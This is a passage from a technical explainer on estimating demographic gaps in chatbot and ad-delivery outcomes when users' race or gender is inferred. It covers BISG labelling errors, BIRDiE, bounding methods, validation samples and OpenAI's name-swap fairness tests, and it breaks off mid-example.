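Labelling errors, which exaggerated the gaps in the mortgage data, can also hide a gap. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) studied such a case in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a platform such as Facebook shows an advertisement for a job or a college to fewer Black people than it should.

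The auditor runs two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, one that might trigger bias and one that is neutral, and compares the Black share of their viewers. Black and white users may spend different amounts of time online or cost different amounts to reach, but these differences affect both advertisements, so a gap between the shares points to the platform's algorithm. The auditor chooses an audience that is half Black and half white, but the platform reveals only totals, not who saw each advertisement.

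Imana and colleagues simulated an audience of 30,000 people, half labelled Black and half labelled white, using BISG's error rates for North Carolina voters at a 50% threshold. Of those labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups, while 14% of those labelled white were Black. The audience actually contained 9,621 Black people and 19,460 white people, so it was about one-third Black.

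In the simulation, the platform showed the neutral advertisement to 6.5% of people. It showed the other advertisement to Black people at 0.87 times that rate and to everyone else at 1.13 times that rate.

| | Auditor knows each person's race | Auditor infers race |
|---|---|---|
| Measured Black share of viewers, neutral advertisement | 50% | 50% |
| Measured Black share of viewers, other advertisement | 43% | 48% |
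| Difference | 7 points | 2 points |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.07 | 1.39 |

An auditor using inferred race would find no significant evidence of bias, as the attenuation formula predicts. About 50% of the people labelled Black were Black, and 86% of those labelled white were not Black, so the measured difference in delivery rates is about 36% of the true difference (0.50 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.36).

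Small audits are the most likely to miss bias. With an audience of 10,000, or about 650 views per advertisement, the auditor would miss skew that was detectable with true race if the platform showed the advertisement to Black people about 8% to 26% less often than normal. A larger audience or a stricter BISG threshold narrows that range. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but the auditor then needs a larger pool of names.

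Imana and colleagues proved that labelling errors always make skew look smaller, although they had expected the errors to exaggerate it in some cases. Their proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race and that this response is unrelated to the labelling errors. They defend the assumption by noting that Meta's algorithm uses detailed behavioural data, which probably tracks true race more closely than BISG does.

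The assumption may still fail. BISG often mislabels Black people who live in wealthy, mostly white areas, and an algorithm that relies on interests and location may also treat them more like their white neighbours. The auditor would then count the Black users least affected by the bias as white, and could overstate the skew.

### Correcting the advertising audit

Imana and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the platform's totals and BISG's error rates. Let *p* be the share of people labelled Black who aren't Black, and *q* the share of people labelled white who are Black. The auditor doesn't know the normal delivery rate *R* or the skew *S*, but both affect the observed totals. With *N* people in each labelled half of the audience,

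viewers labelled Black = N × R × [S × (1 − p) + (2 − S) × p]

viewers labelled white = N × R × [S × q + (2 − S) × (1 − q)]

The auditor solves these two equations for *R* and *S*, then uses them to estimate the true numbers of Black and white viewers. In the example, the auditor sees 976 viewers labelled Black and 1,065 labelled white. The equations give a delivery rate of 6.5% and a skew of 0.87, which imply 544 Black and 1,429 white viewers. The Black share is 28% for this advertisement and 33% for the neutral one, and the test statistic rises to 3.73.

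The estimate of the skew is useful, but the new test statistic overstates significance. The correction magnifies random noise along with the small observed difference, yet the significance test treats the estimated counts as if the auditor had observed each viewer's race. By a rough calculation, an auditor who applied the test to a platform with no skew would wrongly report bias in about a fifth to a quarter of audits, instead of the intended 5%. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because they used expected counts without random variation. The researchers acknowledge that their method also doesn't account for uncertainty in the error rates.

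A larger audience is a safer way to detect the skew. In this example, raising the audience from 30,000 to about 42,000 people would bring the expected test statistic up to 1.64 without any correction, but a reliable test would need considerably more people. The auditor could then use the correction to help estimate the size of the skew.

An outside auditor could face the same limits if a chatbot's developer released only the total number of refusals for each inferred group. The auditor could use similar equations, but would need error rates measured on that chatbot's users and evidence that the errors were unrelated to refusals. The errors are less likely to be unrelated to refusals when the developer infers groups from conversations.

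### Acting on inferred groups

Labelling errors can do more harm when a developer uses the labels to change how its system treats people. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested this with an algorithm that LinkedIn developed to reorder a ranked list of job candidates so that each group gets at least its proportional share of the top places. If women are 20% of the candidates, at least two of the first ten must be women.

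The researchers ran the algorithm on ranked lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. The people on the lists had stated their gender, and crowd workers judged their race or ethnicity from photographs. The researchers compared the results from these labels with the results from labels that software had inferred from names or faces.

The algorithm made the chess ranking much more representative when it used the reference labels, but it did far worse with inferred labels. One combination of name tools left the ranking less fair than the unadjusted one. That combination misclassified 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm therefore counted the wrong people towards the Hispanic share, and the actual Hispanic men were less represented than in the original list.

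The name tools also mislabelled some highly ranked Asian men as women. The algorithm therefore overcounted the women in the top places and moved actual women up less. On the equestrian list, the inferred labels worked better on average, but some white women gained many places because the software had labelled them as Asian men.

Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred demographics in such algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. The race labels they treated as correct were crowd workers' impressions, so the study can't show precisely how each person's own racial group would have fared. The gender results, which don't have this weakness, support the same advice.

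A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake. In the earlier example with no true gap, a program correctly labelled all the men but only the women who sent non-technical prompts, and the measured success rates were 86.7% for men and 80% for women. Suppose the developer gave accounts labelled as women a better model until their success rate also reached 86.7%. The audit would then show no gap, but the actual success rates would be 88.3% for women and 85% for men, a gap of 3.3 points created by the developer. Men who asked non-technical questions would get worse answers than women who asked the same questions.

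### When the direction is unreliable

Many audits need only the direction of a gap, which is enough to prompt further investigation. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues tested inferred race against the race Uber users had reported. According to Imana and colleagues, inferred race led to large errors in the size of racial gaps, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but could still be useful for finding their direction.

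That is encouraging, but it comes from one company, and the quality of an Uber ride doesn't depend on a piece of text that also determines the rider's label. To see when the direction is at risk, an auditor can split the measured gap into two parts:

measured gap = true gap × (precision for men + precision for women − 1) + (m − w)

Here *m* is how much better people labelled as men do, on average, than is usual for their true gender, and *w* is the same figure for people labelled as women. In the reversed-gap example, the true gap is 10 points, but the first part is zero because the labels are no better than random. Everyone labelled a man does 5 points worse than is usual for their true gender, because technical prompts are harder, and everyone labelled a woman does 5 points better. The measured gap is therefore −10 points.

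The measured gap has the wrong sign whenever the second part has the opposite sign to the first and is larger. With Llama's precision, a true gap of 10 points contributes 5.5 points to the measured gap, so only a large difference related to topics or writing style could reverse it. A true gap of 2 points contributes 1.1 points. A chatbot that refuses 10% of medical questions and 2% of others could easily produce a difference larger than 1.1 points if the labels depend on whether people ask about their health.

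The direction of a measured gap is thus most reliable when the gap is large, the labels are accurate and the outcome varies little with the features used for labelling. An auditor with a validation sample can estimate *m* and *w* directly. An auditor without one can run the comparison twice, once with labels from account names and once with labels from conversations, since the two methods tend to fail for different people. If both comparisons show the same direction, that is only modest evidence that it is correct, because both methods could still fail for the same users. If name labels show women doing worse and conversation labels show men doing worse, the auditor has no sound basis for reporting either result.

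## Estimators that correct or bound the gap

An auditor who uses hard labels or probability weights can misestimate the gap by an unknown amount. Statisticians have developed several ways to correct or bound this error without asking every user for their gender or race. All of them rely on assumptions that may not hold for a chatbot.

| Approach | What the auditor needs | Main assumption | Result |
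|---|---|---|---|
| BIRDiE | Outcomes, surnames, locations and race probabilities | Among people of the same race and place, surname is unrelated to the outcome | One estimate of the gap |
| Bounds | Outcomes and group probabilities, plus some self-reports for narrower bounds | Both sets of data describe the same population | A range of possible gaps |
| Quantification | Labels, with error rates measured separately for each outcome | The error rates carry over to the users being audited | The group mix among good and bad outcomes |
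| Validation sample | Self-reports from a random subset of users | People who answer resemble those who don't | A corrected gap with a margin of error |

### Solving for the gap with surnames

Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of Black and white users, half with the surname A and half with the surname B. Black users make up 90% of those named A and 10% of those named B. The chatbot refuses 6% of Black users and 4% of white users, but the auditor can see only the rates by surname, which are 5.8% for A and 4.2% for B.

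If surname makes no difference among people of the same race, the auditor can write two equations:

0.9 × Black rate + 0.1 × white rate = 5.8%

0.1 × Black rate + 0.9 × white rate = 4.2%

The only solution is 6% and 4%, so the auditor recovers the true gap of 2 points. Hard labels would have given 1.6 points and probability weights 1.28.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). Real data contain thousands of surnames, which give far more equations than unknowns, and BIRDiE estimates the rates that best fit those equations.

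The program starts with a guess, such as the weighted estimates of 5.64% and 4.36%. It then uses each person's outcome to update their race probability:

P(Black | surname, refused) = P(Black | surname) × Black rate ÷ [P(Black | surname) × Black rate + P(white | surname) × white rate]

For a refused person named A, the probability of being Black rises from 90% to 92%. The program recalculates both refusal rates with the updated probabilities, which widens the gap from 1.28 to 1.74 points. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing, which leaves a gap of 2 points.

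The simplest version of BIRDiE uses one set of rates everywhere, and another estimates separate rates for every place. McCartan and colleagues recommend a compromise that pulls the rates for places with little data towards the overall rates.

The researchers tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with probability weighting, 32.5 with hard labels and 48.5 with BIRDiE. The researchers then applied BIRDiE to 17 million federal tax returns, which don't record race, and estimated that 10.6% of white filers and 6.5% of Black filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction.

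A simpler method regresses the outcome on the race probabilities. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) explain when this works in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. They tested it on partly simulated data based on Los Angeles mortgage applications. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for weighting. They had also replaced the assumed racial mix with one that better matched the applicants, so the regression doesn't account for all of the improvement. McCartan and colleagues warn that a regression can return impossible rates, such as a negative share of refusals.

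### When the user's name affects the answer

BIRDiE's assumption is plausible for party registration, because voters choose their own party and nobody needs to read their surname. It is less plausible for a chatbot, because the model's input can include the user's name. A name stored in the account can enter the input, for example through saved memories, and users include their names in CVs and cover letters.

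Suppose the chatbot in the example refuses 6% of people named A and 4% of people named B, whatever their race. The true rates are then 5.8% for Black users and 4.2% for white users, a gap of 1.6 points. Solving the two equations gives 6.25% and 3.75%, a gap of 2.5 points, while probability weighting gives a gap of exactly 1.6 points.

Which method is right therefore depends on why the gap exists. Weighting is right if the chatbot responds to the name and race makes no further difference. BIRDiE is right if the name makes no difference and race is linked to the outcome in some other way, such as through the subjects people ask about. In a chatbot audit, the outcome could be linked to both the name and race.

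Surnames can also be linked to the outcome through national origin. BISG's single Asian category includes people named Gupta and Nguyen, who may write to a chatbot about different things or in different languages. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer groups, such as Japanese or Vietnamese names, and letting outcomes differ between them. In North Carolina, this changed the estimated registration rates by 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most. Changes of that size matter little when the gap is 54.6 points, but they could be larger than a 2-point gap in refusals.

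For a developer with only vague locations, adding first names would sharpen race probabilities but could make the estimate of the gap worse, because first names can be related to the outcome even among people of the same race. First names are more closely tied to class than surnames are, because parents choose them. They are also related to age, and older users may ask about different things.

Coarse location causes a different problem because it leaves the auditor less sure of each user's race. Suppose the auditor knows only that 60% of people named A and 40% of people named B are Black. A true gap of 2 points then appears as a difference of 0.4 points between the surnames, which the auditor must multiply by five to recover the gap. The multiplier in the original example was 1.25, so the auditor now needs about 16 times as many users for the same precision. A large chatbot may have that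 many users, but multiplying by five also magnifies any effect of the name itself. If being named A raised refusals by 0.2 points, the estimated gap would be about one point too high.

Fisher and colleagues propose estimating race probabilities from surnames alone, without location. The simplest form of their regression assumes that place, like surname, is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. That is doubtful if people in richer areas write more detailed prompts. Leaving out location avoids the assumption about place, but the estimates vary more by chance. This version may suit a chatbot developer, who would lose little useful location data.

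### Ranges of possible gaps

An auditor who doubts all these assumptions can calculate which gaps are possible. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two datasets. One contains outcomes and a proxy such as surname, and the other contains race and the same proxy. No record contains both race and outcome, so many gaps are consistent with the data, and the auditor finds the largest and smallest of them.

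In the original two-surname example, the chatbot refuses 5% of users overall. Each surname has enough Black users and enough white users for either group to account for all of its refusals. The refusal rates could therefore be 10% for Black users and zero for white users, or the reverse, so the gap could be anywhere from −10 to +10 percentage points.

A far better proxy would not help much. If 99% of people named A and 1% of people named B were Black, and the true gap were still 2 points, the range would run from about 0 to 4 points. Few combinations of surname and place are that informative, so for an outcome as rare as a refusal, an auditor can seldom tell from the range even which group fares worse.

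Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, obtain narrower ranges by adding self-reports from a small subset of people. They compare the weighted estimate with a regression estimate, which is the slope of a line fitted to outcomes and group probabilities. With very large samples and correct probabilities,

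weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *B* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and *b* is the estimated probability of membership. The covariance in the weighted formula is positive if members have higher outcomes than non-members with the same probability. The covariance in the regression formula is positive if, within each group, people with higher probabilities have higher outcomes. When both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. When both are negative, it still lies between them, but the estimates are in the opposite order.

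The table shows what these formulas give for the two surnames. In each row, race, surname or both change a person's chance of refusal by the amount shown.

| What changes the chance of refusal | Weighted estimate | True gap | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black (+2 points) | 1.28 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Being named A (+2) | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| Being Black (+1) and being named A (+1) | 1.44 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
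| Being Black (+2) and being named A (−1) | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.75 |

In the last row, both estimates are too low. This could happen if training had made the chatbot more lenient towards names common among Black people, while the subjects Black users asked about still drew more refusals.

The two estimates always have the same sign, because each is the covariance between outcomes and probabilities divided by a positive number. An auditor therefore can't treat their agreement as evidence about the direction of the gap. The evidence has to come from the self-reports, which show whether the two conditions hold.

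Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted voter turnout in six Southern states. For each state they used 150,000 voters and treated race as known for only 1,500 of them. The method's ranges always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and almost always showed its direction. They were 3.8 times narrower on average than the ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method, which ran from about −50 to +50 percentage points.

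Elzayn and colleagues, a team of academic and government researchers, used the method to study whether the US tax authority audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The authority doesn't record race, so the team calculated BISG probabilities for taxpayers and matched some taxpayers to voter records that included self-reported race. Matching avoids the need for a new survey, but taxpayers in those voter records may differ from other taxpayers.

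A chatbot developer would have trouble checking the conditions when the outcome is rare. If the chatbot refuses 5% of users, a sample of 1,500 self-reports will include about 75 people it refused. That is probably too few to establish the sign of either covariance when the gap is small. The conditions would be easier to check for task success, because both successes and failures are common.

### Estimating the mix among refused users

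Machine-learning researchers call estimating group shares "quantification". Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use it to measure gaps between groups. They divide people by outcome, estimate the group mix within each outcome, and calculate each group's outcome rate from those estimates.

In the example at the start, a chatbot refused 60 of 1,000 women and 40 of 1,000 men, and a program mislabelled 20% of each gender. If the errors were unrelated to refusals, the program would label 56 of the 100 refused users as women. The share-correction formula turns this 56% into 60%:

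(0.56 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.60

The same calculation for the 1,900 users whose questions the chatbot answered gives 940 women. The auditor can then calculate that the chatbot refused 60 of 1,000 women and 40 of 1,000 men, a gap of 2 percentage points. Using the labels alone, the auditor would have found a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

Correction can make the estimate worse if the errors are related to the outcome. In the other version of that example, the mislabelled women asked only non-medical questions, which the chatbot rarely refused. The program then labels 64 of the refused users as women, and the gap calculated from the labels alone is 2.8 points. Correcting with the overall error rates would put 73 women among the refused and raise the gap to 4.7 points, much further from the truth.

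Fabris and colleagues avoid this mistake by fitting the correction separately for each outcome, using data on other people whose group is known. Among refused women, the program's recall is 56 out of 60, or 93%, and correcting with this figure brings the estimate back to 60 women.

The method assumes that, within each outcome, the program's error rates for each group are the same in both sets of people. This assumption can fail when a chatbot is updated. If a new version stops refusing medical questions, the women it still refuses will have asked about other subjects, and the program may correctly classify a smaller share of them as women. A developer would then need to measure the error rates again with the new version.

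### Correcting the gap with self-reports

An auditor can use a validation sample to adjust a gap, much as a developer can adjust an estimated user mix. The auditor calculates the gap twice within the sample, once with inferred labels and once with self-reports. The difference shows how far the labels mislead, and the auditor applies it to the gap measured for all users:

corrected gap = gap from labels, all users + (gap from self-reports, sample − gap from labels, sample)

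Suppose the labels show a gap of 2.8 points among all users. In the sample, they show 3.0 points and the self-reports show 2.2. The labels overstate the gap by 0.8 points in the sample, so the corrected gap is 2.0.

This correction works even if the errors depend on topic, writing style or the user's name, because the sample contains the same kinds of errors. It can fail if the people who answer differ from those who don't. As with the user mix, poor labels add little precision to the self-reports. McCartan and colleagues recommend a small survey even when researchers use BIRDiE, because they cannot fully test its assumptions with the outcome data.

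### A test on 19,998 voters

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared many of these methods on the same people. They selected 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race: 5,000 white, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic, 2,998 Asian and 2,000 in other categories. They inferred race with seven traditional tools and three language models, then looked up each voter's party and age.

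Among voters with a party record, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. The paper reports this gap as −0.529 because it subtracts the Black rate from the white rate. The table shows some of the estimates.

| Method | Estimated gap | Error as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 points | −36% |
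| Hard labels from *pyethnicity* | 27.2 points | −49% |
| Hard labels from Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.5 points | −65% |
| Weighting, surname and census tract | 22.2 points | −58% |
| Weighting, surname only | 10.3 points | −81% |
| BIRDiE, surname and census tract | 54.9 points | +4% |
| BIRDiE, surname and county | 54.1 points | +2% |
| BIRDiE, surname only | 55.8 points | +5% |

Estimates from hard labels all understated the gap, by 36% to 65%, and weighted estimates all understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap, even with surnames alone. But the surname-only version put the Black share of the sample at about 15% when it was 25%, so a nearly correct estimate of the gap can come with a badly wrong estimate of the sample's racial mix.

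The BIRDiE figures in the table come from the simplest version, which uses one set of rates for the whole state. Pipal and colleagues also let the rates differ by county, which is harder because half the counties had fewer than 79 sampled voters. These versions understated the gap by 9 to 12 points with surnames alone, but stayed within about 2 points of the true gap with census tracts.

An auditor can look for this problem without self-reports by comparing the estimates from all the versions. The three estimates spanned 14.9 points with surnames alone, 8.2 with counties and 4.3 with census tracts. A wide span is a sign that the probabilities are too vague, but a narrow span is less informative because all the versions could share the same error.

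This is strong evidence that BIRDiE can greatly outperform labels and weights. But party registration is a favourable test, because the gap is very large, both outcomes are common, and the researchers found no sign that party registration varied with how typical a surname was of Black people among voters of the same race and county. An auditor of a chatbot may be looking for a gap of 2 points, which is smaller than some of BIRDiE's errors here. Those errors might shrink with the gap, but any effect of the user's name on the chatbot's responses would not.

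The results for age were also less reassuring. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average. The simplest version of BIRDiE was off by 0.5 to 1.2 years on this gap, depending on the location data. With census tracts and separate county rates, it understated the gap by 2.5 years, more than half its true size.

### When a language model declines to label people

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the least biased hard labels for party registration, but it labelled only 49% of the voters. It explicitly refused to classify 21%, answered "Unknown" for 29%, and put the remaining 1% in a category that the study couldn't use.

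Haiku was right for 89% of the people it labelled in the four main groups, the highest figure of any single tool, partly because it left out difficult names. On the same voters, *pyethnicity* was right for 90%. Its accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers kept only the half of the voters with its most confident predictions.

| Self-report | Share labelled by Haiku | Correct, of those labelled | Correct, of everyone in the group |
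|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33% | 94% | 31% |
| Black | 25% | 67% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 82% | 94% | 77% |
| Asian | 71% | 89% | 63% |

These differences in coverage alone would distort the user mix. Among the voters Haiku labelled, it put the Black share at 9.7%.

Missing labels can also distort a gap. Haiku's labels made white voters appear about 10.3 years older than Black voters, overstating the gap by 6.0 years. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 years of the overstatement and wrong labels for the rest. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so those who received a label were younger than average. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, although they can't confirm this with their data.

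Giving more weight to the Black voters who did get a label would not solve the problem, because they were younger than the ones who didn't. The researchers instead used *pyethnicity* to label everyone Haiku had left out, which brought those people back into the comparison but gave some of them the wrong label. The added labels nearly eliminated the error in the age gap but raised the error in the party gap from 19 to 26 points.

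Coverage also depended on the prompt and the model. In a smaller test, adding each voter's county, which should make the task easier, reduced Haiku's coverage from 54% to 31%. With one wording, Haiku labelled only 1% of people. Two other wordings raised its coverage to 82%, but its accuracy on the people it labelled fell from 80% to about 60%. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about 90% of the voters with the original wording. A developer that switches labelling models or edits its prompt could therefore see its measured gap change even if its chatbot stayed the same.

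Language models can still help with individual labels. Combining their answers with BISG's probabilities raised accuracy from 74% to between 78% and 79%, but did not clearly improve BIRDiE's estimates. The model and BISG both use the surname, so combining them counts the same evidence twice and makes the probabilities too confident.

Researchers have not tested an equivalent of BIRDiE for gender in this way, so an auditor depends more on the labels themselves. Pipal and colleagues gave the tools 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters, deliberately including many unisex names. Genderize.io labelled 79% of the names and chose the more common gender for 70% of those. Haiku labelled 8% and was right for 85% of those. On the names that both labelled, they were equally accurate. An auditor who relied on Haiku would have good labels for a few people with distinctive names and no information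 about most of the others.

The same kind of selection could affect labels that a developer infers from conversations. A language model may label people "Unknown" if they have written very little. If those people stopped using the chatbot because it kept refusing their requests, leaving them out would hide some of the worst outcomes.

### What to report

An audit should report coverage and accuracy for each group, because an overall figure can hide a group that the method mostly leaves out. Measuring either requires a validation sample. Without one, the auditor can still compare outcomes for users with and without a label. The audit should report the model and the exact prompt used for labelling.

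The audit should report the range of estimates from different methods. In the two-surname example, an auditor would report 1.28 points from weighting, 1.6 from hard labels and 2.0 from regression, and explain what has to be true for each to be correct. Averaging them would make little sense because they rest on conflicting assumptions. If the auditor finds that names enter the chatbot's context, the regression estimate becomes harder to defend.

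Finally, the audit should state how small a gap its validation sample could have detected. Suppose the chatbot refuses 6% of women and 4% of men, and the auditor relies on self-reports alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed from each group is

7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,860

That comes to about 3,700 answers. The auditor needs many more if one group is small, because a random sample will contain few of its members.

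The developer can reduce these numbers by using its record of whom the chatbot refused. It can survey equal numbers of refused and other users and compare the share of women in each group. In this example, women are 60% of refused users and 49.5% of the others, a much easier difference to detect. The auditor can then combine these shares with the overall refusal rate to recover the 6% and 4% refusal rates.

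| Share of users in the group with the 6% refusal rate | Answers needed, random sample | Answers needed, half from refused users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,700 | about 700 |
| 10% | about 11,900 | about 1,650 |

The more efficient design is sensitive to who replies. Suppose the chatbot refuses women and men equally often, but 30% of refused women answer the survey and 20% of refused men do. Women will then make up 60% of the answers from refused users, and the auditor will estimate a 2-point gap in refusal rates when there is none.

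## Testing the chatbot with swapped names

The methods so far all try to work out which group each real user belongs to. An auditor can avoid this by inventing the user. The auditor sends the chatbot the same prompt many times, sometimes as Ashley and sometimes as Anthony, and compares the answers. Since nothing else has changed, any consistent difference must come from the name. This is called a counterfactual test because it estimates what the chatbot would have answered if the user's name had been different.

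*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run at OpenAI on real ChatGPT prompts, that compared names associated with two genders and four racial groups. The six models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, are now well out of date, but OpenAI was still using a version of the test in March 2026.

"First-person" fairness means fairness to the person who is chatting. Much earlier research studied people whom an institution judges, such as job applicants, and its results may not apply to chatbot users. Those results can also depend on the format of the test. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which language models choosing between two equally qualified candidates more often picked the one with a female name. When the models rated each résumé separately, the results were closer to parity.

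### How the name reaches the chatbot

ChatGPT can get a user's name from its saved memories or from custom instructions, which are background notes the user writes. The name was the most common single memory. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new answers to it under different stored names. They left out the few messages that mentioned the user's name or revealed the user's gender or race, because a swapped name could contradict them. For example, a message from a mother of two might have been paired with the name Anthony.

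For gender, the researchers used the 15 most common female names and the 15 most common male names in American birth records from 1960 to 2023. More than 98% of the babies with each name were of one gender. For race, they used lists of about 40 first names for each combination of race and gender, such as Lakeisha for Black women and Darius for Black men.

Distinctive names make the test more sensitive, but they don't represent everyone in a group. Many Black Americans have names such as Michael, and the race test doesn't measure how ChatGPT responds to them. A name like Lakeisha may also suggest a person's age or social class, so its effect may not be due to race alone. The Asian lists combine Vietnamese, Chinese, Korean and Indian names, which could dilute an effect limited to one of these groups.

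### How the test scores a pair of answers

A language model, GPT-4o, compared the answers so that staff didn't have to read private chats. It received a prompt and two answers, then chose one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, the reverse would, or neither would. It rated each pair twice, once in each order.

The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which answer went with which name. When they told it in early trials, it labeled almost any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the names.

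The score for a prompt is

score = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that fit it in reverse

One prompt asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects to Anthony 5% of the time and to Ashley about half the time. If Ashley's figure is exactly half, then in 47.5% of random pairs of answers, Ashley gets education projects and Anthony gets engineering projects (0.5 × 0.95). The reverse happens in 2.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o rates every such pair as a stereotype, the score is the difference, 45%.

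The score needs the subtraction because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the name stays the same. If both names got childhood projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype by chance. Another quarter would fit the reverse, so the score would be zero.

For each comparison, the researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments by showing about 50 pairs of answers to 40 people, 20 from each of the two groups compared. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the average human rating and how often the two agreed in direction.

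| Groups compared | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white people | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white people | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white people | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender ratings are thus a good guide to what people consider a harmful stereotype, but the ratings for Hispanic names are a poor one. Eloundou and colleagues also tried models from other companies as raters and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better. However, their figures include one exception, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice that of GPT-4o. An auditor should therefore choose and check the rater separately for each group.

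### What OpenAI found

The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random English prompts on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between female and male names and by at most 0.15% between racial groups. This result is the closest to what a disparate-impact audit measures, but it depends on GPT-4o's ratings, and GPT-4o may miss the same factual errors as GPT-4o mini. The human check covered stereotypes but not the quality of answers.

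OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains on older models. The researchers grouped prompts into 66 common tasks, such as debugging code, writing a cover letter and identifying medical symptoms, which covered about a third of all prompts. Writing a story produced the most stereotypes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of any model. All the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

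An outside auditor would need a large sample to detect such a small effect, and could easily miss it with a few hundred prompts. In GPT-4o mini's answers, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as ordinary ones. If each rating were a yes or no, an auditor would need roughly 10,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a score of 0.1%.

GPT-4o also compared the answers for differences that weren't necessarily harmful. It rated the answer to the female name as simpler and more general in language in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Answers to male names were slightly more technical. In career advice, female names got the friendlier answer 53.5% of the time. People agreed only weakly with GPT-4o's ratings of features such as simple language, so these small differences are less certain than the gender stereotype scores. It is also debatable whether a simpler answer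 is worse.

The study provides little information about refusals because the paper doesn't include refusal rates by group. The researchers removed refusals from the main analysis and checked them separately because GPT-4o tended to rate the difference as harmful when ChatGPT refused one name and answered the other, even if ChatGPT refused both names equally often overall.

### Post-training and newer models

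Post-training is the later stage of a model's training, in which the developer shapes how it behaves, partly by rewarding good answers. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage, using a random sample of chats and 18 tasks that had shown bias. After post-training, stereotype rates were about 37% of their earlier level for GPT-4 Turbo, 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-4o mini.

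One user asked, "What is 44:4". Before post-training, GPT-4o mini's answer was about a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was given as Melissa, and about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was given as Anthony. After post-training, the answer for both names was that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Post-training makes answers more accurate as well as less stereotyped, so this comparison can't show whether any step aimed specifically at bias caused the change.

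OpenAI has since turned the study into a shorter test for new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), an invented user gives a typically male or female name, the model greets the user by that name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still rates the answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, or slightly better.

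The new test has more than 600 prompts, all chosen because GPT-4o mini gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary prompts, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That adjustment may not suit a newer model. If GPT-5.4 has different weaknesses from GPT-4o mini, it could do well on these prompts and worse on others that the test leaves out. The test also compares only male and female names, so it provides no evidence about race.

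Outside researchers can't replay private chats, but they can run the original test on public prompts because Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions they gave the models. According to one instruction, a user's profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, and the model should mention it only when directly relevant. Names might have a larger effect on a chatbot without that instruction, even one that uses the same model.

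### A gap that name-swapping can't find

Suppose a chatbot ignores names and gives useful answers to 90% of prompts in standard English and 80% of prompts in African American English. Black users write 40% of their prompts in African American English, and white users write none of theirs that way.

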